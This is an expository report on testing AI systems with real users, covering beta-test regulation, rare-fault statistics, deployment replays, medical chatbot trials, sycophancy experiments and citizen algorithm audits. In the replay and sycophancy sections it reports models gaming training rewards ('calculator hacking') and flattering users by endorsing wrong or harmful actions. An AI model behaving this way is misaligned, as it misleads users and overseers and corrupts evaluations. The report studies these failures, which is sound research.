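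Raising the maximum number of testers makes the test more likely to produce information, but the testers' use of the system also harms other people. Guerreiro and colleagues write the probability that a test with *m* users produces information as (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users that guarantees information and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller *α* is, the more likely a test with only a few users is to produce information.

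Suppose that 200 testers in the town would guarantee an answer, *α* is one half, and the two periods matter equally. The best test then has only about 12 people and a one-in-four chance of revealing anything. Each tester adds $400 of net harm, so the added harm of a larger test would outweigh the value of the extra information. If the test reveals nothing, which happens three times in four, the regulator keeps its original estimate and the system stays off the market.

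An unregulated developer worried enough to run a test would use more people than this, because it ignores most of the harm to the neighbours. In the model, society would be better off if developers tested more systems, each on fewer people.

Regulators already use similar arrangements elsewhere. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, where firms test financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer choosing to learn about risks before a wider launch, although no regulator set the size of that test or ruled on its result.

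### What the model takes for granted

The rule works only if the harm can show up in a small group before the test ends. The 2023 paper assumed that any test would reveal the harm perfectly. In the later versions, effects in the first period can differ from the long-run effects by a random amount, and some uncertainty remains after the test. The random amount averages zero, so early results do not, on average, understate the harm.

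Many harms build up slowly. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people who rely on language models may neglect the long-run effects on their memory. A two-week test of a homework assistant could show better homework but miss any memory loss. Recruiting more pupils would not help, because the test would understate the harm for all of them.

Other harms may not appear until a large part of the population uses the system. The paper's example of harm to others is an app that polarises voters. A dozen people using such an app would have no visible effect on an election. The 2024 revision considered the case where small tests are unlikely to reveal anything (*α* above 1). Beta testing is then no longer useful, and the developer either releases the system to enough people to be sure of an answer or does not release it at all. The 2026 version assumes *α* below 1, which guarantees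 that some test is worthwhile.

The regulator in the model also knows whether a test has produced information. A real regulator who receives no complaints after a month has to work out whether the system is harmless or the test was too small. In the model, a risky system stays off the market if its test is uninformative, but a company that finds no problems in a beta test will normally treat that as a reason to launch.

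The paper also assumes that withdrawing the system stops the harm. If release is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, a later decision to withdraw the system is useless. The regulator should then allow the systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. The rule is also "optimal" only by the regulator's beliefs about risk, which the paper uses to judge every outcome. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule will keep good systems off the market, and this will still count as a success in the model.

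### The arithmetic of finding a fault

How much a small test reveals depends largely on how often the fault occurs. Suppose it appears in a proportion *p* of conversations and testers hold *n* independent conversations. Each one has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing without the fault, so all of them pass without it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of seeing it at least once is therefore:

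P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Usability researchers were using this formula by the early 1990s to decide how many people should test a piece of software. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer fitted a curve of this kind to 11 studies in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993). Nielsen later reported that a single user found 31% of a design's problems on average. With *p* = 0.31, five users find about 84% of them. On that basis, Nielsen's essay *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (2000) recommended, as a rule of thumb, testing with five people, fixing the problems they found, and testing again with another five. This suits a designer improving a website, but Nielsen did not offer it as a way to certify that a product was safe.

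Critics soon found cases in which five users were far too few. Jared Spool and Will Schroeder (2001) tested websites with 49 people and reported that the first five had found only 35% of the problems. Laura Faulkner (2003) tested 60 people and then drew random groups of five from the results. The average group found about 85% of the problems, as the rule predicts, but one group found only 55%.

An average value of *p* can also be misleading. Suppose half of a program's faults affect 60% of users and the other half affect 2%. The average is 31%, as in Nielsen's figures. Five users will find 99% of the common faults but only about 10% of the rare ones. That is 54% of all faults, instead of the 84% they would find if every fault affected 31% of users. Nearly all the faults they miss are rare, but a rare fault can still hurt many people in a system with millions of users.

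#### One fault in 10,000 conversations

If a chatbot gives a dangerously wrong answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, testers have about a 9.5% chance of seeing the fault at least once in 1,000 conversations. They would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. The 12 testers in the town, with one conversation each, would have about a 1 in 800 chance.

If a test of 1,000 conversations finds no faults, testers can be 95% confident only that the true fault rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A service that handles a million conversations a day could have a rate just under that limit and give nearly 3,000 bad answers daily.

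Choosing the right testers can greatly reduce the number of conversations needed. Suppose the chatbot advises people on welfare benefits, and its fault affects only carers, who make up 1% of its users. It gives them a wrong answer in 1 of every 100 conversations, so the rate across all users is still 1 in 10,000. A test with carers needs only 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, while a test with ordinary users needs about 30,000. This is a strong practical reason to recruit testers from the groups that a system might fail. The households in the economic model are all identical, so it cannot show the benefit of choosing some testers over others.

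But the developer has to know which group to recruit, and the carers have to notice that the answer is wrong. If the chatbot confidently states the wrong earnings limit, most of them may believe it. If testers recognise only one fault in five, the rate at which they notice faults falls from 1 in 100 conversations to 1 in 500, and the chance that 300 conversations will reveal the problem drops to about 45%. Raising it back to 95% would take about 1,500 conversations, or someone who knows the rules and can check the answers.

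Repeated conversations with the same person also reveal less than conversations with new people. If 30 carers have ten conversations each, the test includes 300 conversations, but each carer will probably ask about the same circumstances every time. In the extreme case, a carer's circumstances trigger the fault in all ten conversations or in none. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and the chance of finding the fault is 26%, even if every carer would recognise it.

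### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Most panels of volunteers cannot hold tens of thousands of conversations, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets a safe answer today might get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measured the probability of a bad answer for each prompt, instead of recording only whether one had appeared.

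If the prompts have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This is the fault-discovery formula with a separate probability for each prompt. Much of the risk usually comes from the few worst prompts, so Jones and colleagues took the ten highest probabilities in a test set. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the highest probabilities rise in roughly a straight line as the number of prompts grows, so extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number.

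Researchers tested this method on requests for help with making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. For the single worst prompt, the method's predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An error by a factor of ten is large, but developers can still use such a forecast to anticipate a failure that has not yet appeared in testing. A language model wrote the prompts, so the experiment did not test whether forecasts based on a few hundred real users would be equally good.

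*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers far more often. They sample answers from this version, then adjust for how likely the original model is to give the same answers. For instance, if the unsafe version gives a harmful answer in 50 of 500 attempts, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely from the original model, the estimate for the original is 1 in 10,000. The researchers report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of that size, but someone still has to think of the prompt.

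The correction works best when the altered model fails in the same ways as the original, but this is hard to arrange. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion responses from a small language model and picked out unwanted behaviours, such as swearing, with frequencies from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. They then tested various methods for producing realistic examples of each behaviour with little compute, and none succeeded. Instructing the model to misbehave took little compute, but its bad answers differed from the ones it gave naturally. Training it on real examples gave more realistic results, but the researchers first had to find those examples by sampling the original model a great many times, which they wanted to avoid.

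#### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI can draw realistic tests more directly from its records of what users have asked. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team ran the same checks on real conversations to see whether the test had predicted the new model's behaviour correctly. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

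When a misbehaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories it was right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the replays. The predicted frequencies were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, the method did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, partly because many rates had barely changed.

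The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward a model gets in training that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues also set a detection limit of about 3 in 100,000 for new kinds of misbehaviour. The discovery formula gives about 100,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing something that rare at least once.

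This is a much larger sample than any panel of volunteers could provide, and it comes from real users. But those users do not take part in the evaluation. OpenAI chose the 20 categories, and its grading model determined what counted as a failure. The model graded only the next reply, so the test could not show whether someone later acted on bad advice. If the grading model misses a wrong earnings limit, as most of the carers did, a million replays will not reveal the error.

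The method also favours the developer over outside testers. OpenAI's alignment team acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get the private conversations such tests depend on, while OpenAI says it has already used the results in deployment decisions. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute and found the resulting predictions weaker but still informative.

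### When later use differs from the test

These calculations all assume that the test resembles later use. If a fault appears only when a chatbot is connected to a hospital's records, and nobody connects it during the test, *p* is zero in the test and no number of conversations will reveal the fault. Jones and colleagues studied only what happens when the number of queries grows and the kinds of query stay the same. They acknowledged that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may put it to new uses.

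Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the problem is more fundamental, because no theory connects a language model's answer to one question with its answer to the next. By contrast, physicists know how speed affects the force of a collision, so they can infer that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30 km/h. Drug trials similarly rely on theories about, for example, how body weight affects a dose. The paper gives the example of a talking toy that passes a safety test by refusing every dangerous request. By coincidence, all the dangerous requests in the test contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do, so the toy may have learned only to refuse requests with that word. It could then answer a child who asks how to build a bomb without saying "help".

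They concluded that no benchmark, however large, can show how a model will behave in future, and they called for human oversight of every high-risk use. If they were right about benchmarks, the two-stage rule would fail too, because the regulator would learn nothing from the first stage.

However, the conclusion is too strong. A polling company can forecast an election without a theory of why each person votes as they do, if it asks a representative sample. The toy's test fails because somebody invented the questions. A random sample of what children say to the toy would soon include a dangerous request without the word "help". In OpenAI's replays, researchers with no causal theory of the model also predicted most of the large changes in its behaviour.

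Those results also show that a test has to resemble real use closely. Williams and colleagues separated the errors caused by using older conversations from those caused by differences between the test environment and the live product, such as tools that responded differently. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. They calculated that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Old conversations were a good guide because ChatGPT's users kept asking for much the same things. A developer launching a new kind of product has no such records, so it would have to recruit people to use the product where it will operate.

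## Randomised experiments with members of the public

To learn what people do with a chatbot's advice, researchers can recruit people, give some of them the chatbot and the rest something else, and compare how the groups fare. Old conversations can help predict what a chatbot will write, but they seldom show what people did afterwards. Researchers have run these experiments most thoroughly for medical advice, which is also a common use of chatbots. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health-related conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which concerned the user's own symptoms or condition.

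### The Oxford trial

In the autumn of 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom what they would do about an illness described to them in writing. They published the trial in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the team merged their lists into an answer key. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The description also includes the student's engineering degree and general medical history, so participants had to work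 out which details mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care for each and naming the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

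When the team gave the scenarios directly to the three models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success. For example, if a third of the chatbot users had succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. The control group was also more likely to name one of the especially serious conditions on the doctors' list. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on the course of action. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

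Chatbot users in the trial were worse than the other participants at identifying what might be causing the symptoms, but about as good at deciding where to go for help, which probably matters more to a sick person. The team's conclusion, in its plain-language summary, that people "are better off not using chatbots" is therefore too strong.

### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues kept the conversations, so they could check whether the chatbot had ever mentioned a relevant condition to the participant.

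| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the success rate was about 26 percentage points lower in conversations with participants than when the chatbots were given the full scenario. It was at least another 34 points lower in participants' final answers, so more than half of the loss came after the chatbots had mentioned a right answer.

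The first loss arose partly because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

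The chatbots also misread what people did tell them. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the illness. Another recommended part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two participants gave GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care to the one who added that the headache had come on suddenly, but advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

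The second loss arose because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, attributes this kind of difficulty to a lack of training. Laypeople have little independent basis for checking a recommendation, so they depend more on the system's suggestions.

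Some participants still did well. One appears to have deliberately withheld a symptom and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions. Another, given the kidney-stone scenario, steered Llama 3 away from a misreading and reached the right conclusion.

These transcripts complicate the argument that users know things developers do not. The person GPT-4o told to lie down had no reason to complain, because the advice sounded sensible. The researchers found the fault by comparing two conversations and checking both against the doctors' answers. Ordinary users were essential to the discovery, because a doctor writing a test prompt would probably have included the word "suddenly", but the users did not notice the problem themselves.

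### Exam questions and simulated patients

A developer might hope to predict such failures without recruiting anyone. Bean and colleagues checked two cheaper methods against their results.

The researchers first tried MedQA, a widely used benchmark made from medical licensing exams. They took 236 questions on the conditions in their scenarios, and the models mostly scored above the 60% needed to pass. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the researchers compared the model's exam score with the success of the people who had used it. The exam score was higher than participants' success at naming conditions in all 30 cases, and higher than their success at choosing the course of action in 26. In several cases a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

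The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results, so a developer could not have used them to predict which conditions would cause trouble. A constant gap between the two would have mattered little, because a developer could have subtracted it.

The other method used simulated users, language models playing the part of a person. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, told it not to invent symptoms, and had it consult each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rates for real participants. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

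The simulation predicted real people's difficulties poorly. When the simulated patients' accuracy on the course of action was 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, real participants' accuracy was about 2 to 3 points higher. Simulated and real accuracy in naming conditions showed no relationship. A likely reason is that GPT-4o can still identify which symptoms matter when it plays a patient who can't, so it reports them in an orderly way that a worried person might not.

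Each of these comparisons rests on ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide and the researchers could have missed a modest relationship. They used one simulator with one set of instructions, and they added the tests without human participants after registering their plan for the trial. They tested only three models, so they could not establish whether a model with much better exam results would help its users more. A better simulator may exist by now, but a developer would need results from real people to confirm that.

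It still makes sense to run simulated tests before recruiting people, because an emergency can be simulated hundreds of times without harming anyone. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated tests of health chatbots for Kenya, India and South Africa. In the Kenyan test, of a chatbot that coaches people on diabetes and diet, some simulated users mention emergency symptoms while asking a routine question about food.

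Bean and colleagues recommended that developers, policymakers and regulators treat testing with human users as a foundation for evaluating medical chatbots before deployment. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the trial, compared such tests to the clinical trials required for new drugs. The proposal is for user testing rather than participatory evaluation, because doctors chose the scenarios and decided which answers were right. It leaves open whether a developer could run the test itself and what would happen if the system failed.

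### What the trial leaves uncertain

Participants in the trial read about symptoms they did not have. Someone reading about a headache cannot feel whether it is getting worse, and may not try very hard for a payment of £2.25. Real patients would know their own history and have more reason to keep asking questions, but they might also be frightened or in pain, so they could do better or worse than the participants did. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the researchers warned that results for rarer ones might differ.

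Technical faults during the trial stopped the models from replying, so the team had to replace 98 participants and adjust its rule for when to stop collecting data. Another 101 people dropped out after starting the main task, at similar rates in all four groups, so dropouts probably do not explain the difference between the groups.

The chatbots did no better than the control group, even though earlier research had suggested that the control group's method, looking things up online, helps people very little. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites a study in which only a small fraction of people changed their diagnosis or choice of care after an internet search.

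The team made the conversations public, and other researchers have reused them. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters scored twelve of the conversations with a checklist for doctors' communication skills, without knowing which participants had chosen correctly. When a model once failed to reply, one rater took it for a technical fault and the other for hostility. Checking a participant's decision against an answer key leaves much less room for such disagreement.

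The trial's biggest limitation is that developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. A model that asked when a headache began could prevent some of the worst errors in the transcripts. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether their users would do better too. The trial's percentages describe chatbots from 2024 and should not be applied to current ones. Its evidence about testing methods remains more relevant, because developers still use exam questions and simulated patients to judge systems that real people will use.

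### Later trials and users who benefited

The closest repeat is a much larger trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, with 6,360 adults and 48 short medical stories. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists it as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Participants first guess what is wrong and how soon the patient needs care. They then answer again using either a search engine or the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, so the researchers can see who changed a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers also tested 33 experienced doctors on the same stories.

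The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. One of the trial's exclusion rules could favour the chatbot. The researchers exclude people in the search group who finish in under three minutes, but the cutoff for the chatbot group is six minutes. Someone who rushed through in four minutes could therefore lower the search group's results but would be excluded from the DeepSeek group, although the cutoffs may differ because chatbot conversations take longer.

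A second trial is designed to address the failures in the Oxford transcripts. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes the trial, which is at Lahore University of Management Sciences and still recruiting. The trial compares an ordinary chatbot with a more structured one for people who leave out symptoms or misinterpret the advice.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports an experiment in which researchers randomly gave 34 medical students access to a language model and compared them with 34 who had none. Students with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. Medical students probably know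 which findings to give the model and can recognise a good suggestion, while the Oxford participants had trouble with both.

Training does not guarantee a benefit, though. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomised trials with doctors. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial, doctors who worked with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but no better than the AI alone.

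Some studies have involved real patients. Cheng's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues, who followed how people's plans and actual care changed after they used an AI symptom checker. They found that people became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Google had a chatbot take medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported that the physicians never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The supervision protected the patients, but the study had no comparison group, and with only 98 conversations, the true rate of those needing a safety stop could still be about 3%.

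*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment that found effects role-play could not have revealed. Researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot and then examined their physicians' decisions. The chatbot changed what patients knew and asked for, which changed their care, especially when they saw physicians whose decisions it had the most scope to alter. Care did not change for the same physicians' patients who had no chatbot. The paper attributes the direction of the effect to cautious rules that developers had trained into the model, and warns that developers' aims may differ from those of the health system. Individual patients would have had trouble spotting this influence because each had only one consultation to judge from.

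### Advice that people like

In a survey after the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions, although they had been worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care. A company that relied on this survey would have judged GPT-4o favourably.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this gap between approval and results directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. One dataset had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.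 Given 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

The researchers then ran two experiments to see how this affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read either a flattering AI reply or one that agreed with the community. In the second, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and another to endorse them less often.

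Participants who talked to the flattering version about their own conflict rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale, a 25% increase over the other group. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 62% and 28%. This may be partly because the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

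Participants in both experiments rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. The flattering version would therefore have won an A/B test that relied on such ratings, much as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did well in its tests in April 2025. Recruiting more users would have made the developer more confident in the wrong choice without correcting it.

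The experiments measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and some who did not intend to apologise may have done so the next day. Every participant also got a reply from one version of the chatbot or the other, so the difference between the groups could be partly due to the less flattering version making people humbler than they would have been on their own. Even with these limitations, user ratings look like a poor guide, because people gave higher ratings to the version that made them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends.

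### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Some effects take longer than one conversation to appear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to nine groups, combining three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked).

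Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life. Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes for these changes, such as holidays or the season.

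The comparisons between versions are more reliable. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. The differences were tiny, at most about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and they faded or reversed among heavy users. People assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything.

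Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. But they chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The voices also increased daily use, from 4.4 minutes with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for time therefore means comparing text users who spent unusually long on the chatbot with ordinary voice users, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

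Time spent was a poor guide to how people fared. Participants used the engaging voice the most, yet that version had the lowest dependence scores after the adjustment. The heaviest users of any version had the highest scores. A developer who looked only at average usage would have missed both patterns. OpenAI's offline tests for emotional reliance could not reveal them either, because those tests have no human participants who could become lonelier.

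### Liking a system and being better off

User approval covers how people rate a system, whether they trust it, and whether they would use it again. User welfare is what happens to them because of the system, such as whether they get the right treatment or keep a friend. A developer can measure approval with a thumbs-up button, but measuring welfare requires deciding in advance what counts as a good result, then comparing people who used the system with similar people who did not or who used a different version.

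Researchers still often measure whether users approve of a system rather than whether it helps them. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that research on symptom-checking chatbots rests largely on what people say they intend to do, with little observation of what they did. Even a careful experiment can have this limitation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which was offered to 5,960 users of Google's health app, compared an ordinary chatbot with two designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Users of the specialised versions more often felt prepared, knew what they wanted to ask, and wanted to use the tool again. Independent clinicians also judged the specialised versions' conversations more comprehensive, which is better evidence than users' opinions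 alone. But participants answered the survey immediately after the conversation, before they could know whether the appointment had gone any better.

Approval is still worth measuring. People will not use a system they find tiresome, and only they can say whether an answer humiliated them. Their opinions also matter when deciding what to measure. Cheng and colleagues treated willingness to repair a relationship as a good result, which is reasonable for the minor conflicts in their experiment, but someone trying to leave a controlling partner might be better off less willing to repair the relationship. In a participatory evaluation, users could help choose which results count before the test began. The researchers would then check whether those results came about, whatever users thought of the chatbot.

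Such tests need not be expensive. The Oxford team paid its participants about £2,900 in total, not counting the cost of the doctors' and researchers' time, and collected its data in under eight weeks. OpenAI issued major updates to GPT-4o roughly every ten weeks, so it could have run a trial of that size on each one.

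## Studies in which ordinary people audit an AI system

Participants in the Oxford trial did not need to notice the chatbots' faults to expose them. In user-driven audits, non-specialists choose what to look for and gather the evidence, so these audits test more directly whether users can find problems that developers miss.

### Audits that begin in everyday use

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) named an existing practice in which people notice a system behaving badly during ordinary use and begin to investigate it. The paper describes four stages: a user notices a possible fault, the user tells other people, they propose and test explanations together, and ideally somebody fixes the fault. Some audits end before the last stage. In one of the paper's cases, small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp was filtering reviews to the disadvantage of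 businesses that did not advertise with it, and they worked together to check.

In an everyday audit, the participants decide what to do next. When researchers instead hire a crowd of testers online, they divide the work into small tasks and interpret the results themselves, and the workers may not know what the whole exercise is for.

Shen and colleagues wrote that formal audits can miss faults because the auditors may lack the background to recognise a harm, the harm may appear only in a particular social setting, or people may use the system in ways nobody expected. One product team spent months looking for gender and racial bias in software that wrote captions for images. After the software was released, the team learned that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

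The users in that case found a problem the developers had missed, but they may not have been better at searching. Far more people use a released product than test it before release, and they run it on far more images. The paper also covers only cases in which users noticed a problem, so it cannot show how often users miss one.

#### Who does the work

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley et al., 2023) studied 17,984 tweets about four well-known cases. The first was the racial bias that Twitter users suspected in the site's image-cropping tool. The second was ImageNet Roulette, an art project that labelled people's photographs to expose offensive categories in a dataset widely used to train AI. The third was Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs in the style of old European paintings and tended to make people of colour look white. The fourth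 was the Apple Card, a credit card that some applicants said gave women lower limits than their husbands.

The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand according to what each contributed, then trained a classifier, which was 88% accurate, to sort the rest.

| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
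| Supplied evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spread information about the case | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Put the case in a wider context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacted, usually with emotion | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

In each case, between 86% and 94% of participants posted only once, and very few proposed an explanation. Li and colleagues argued that short, angry posts still mattered because together they drew the attention of journalists and the authorities.

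The Apple Card and Portrait AI cases suggest that this attention depends more on who complains than on how much evidence they have. David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer, started the Apple Card complaint by tweeting that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar experience, and New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within two days of the first tweet. About a year and a half later, the regulator reported finding no illegal discrimination, although a critic writing in TechCrunch thought its methods fell well short of a modern audit. Evidence made up a much larger share of what Portrait AI's users posted, often just their own portraits, but no celebrity took up the case and few newspapers covered it. The developer added an apology to the app's description but had not fixed the fault when the paper was written.

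An audit can therefore become famous despite being mistaken, or remain obscure and change nothing despite being right. Four prominent cases are too few to show how often either happens.

### How people search when someone asks them to

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) watched people deliberately look for harmful behaviour in algorithms. They recruited 23 participants from varied backgrounds and gave priority to people from marginalised groups.

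In the first phase, each participant spent about an hour using Google Images and thinking aloud. The researchers had them search for pictures of a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding, expecting the results to be skewed. Participants then tried searches of their own. In the second phase, 22 of them kept a diary for 14 days, recording possible harms they came across online, with a screenshot and an explanation of who might suffer. In the third phase, groups of three to five people discussed some of these entries and wrote a joint report on one of them.

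Participants usually spotted the biases the researchers had expected, and often found more. For example, the researchers had noticed that the wedding pictures left out same-sex couples, and many participants added that disabled people were missing too. The diaries produced 160 reports, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searching. Participants both connected the problem to an algorithm and described it as harmful in only 77 of them. The other reports were not necessarily wrong, since the researchers had encouraged people to send in doubtful cases, but a developer would have to do a lot of sorting.

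#### Where experience helps and where it misleads

Participants often drew on their own experience when deciding where to look. One plus-size participant noticed that body size varied little in pictures of a "group of people". Another, whose family had searched online when a child was being assessed for autism, could explain why it was misleading for a search on disability to return mostly pictures of wheelchairs and canes.

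Participants' experience also misled them. Some searched for a term because they expected a biased result, then concluded on little or no evidence that they had found one. DeVos and colleagues suspected confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already believes. Other participants overlooked a possible bias because they shared it. One saw no problem in results that showed beautiful women wearing makeup, because the participant felt women should look that way. Looking at results for the same search, one person thought every race was represented, while another saw no variety in skin tone.

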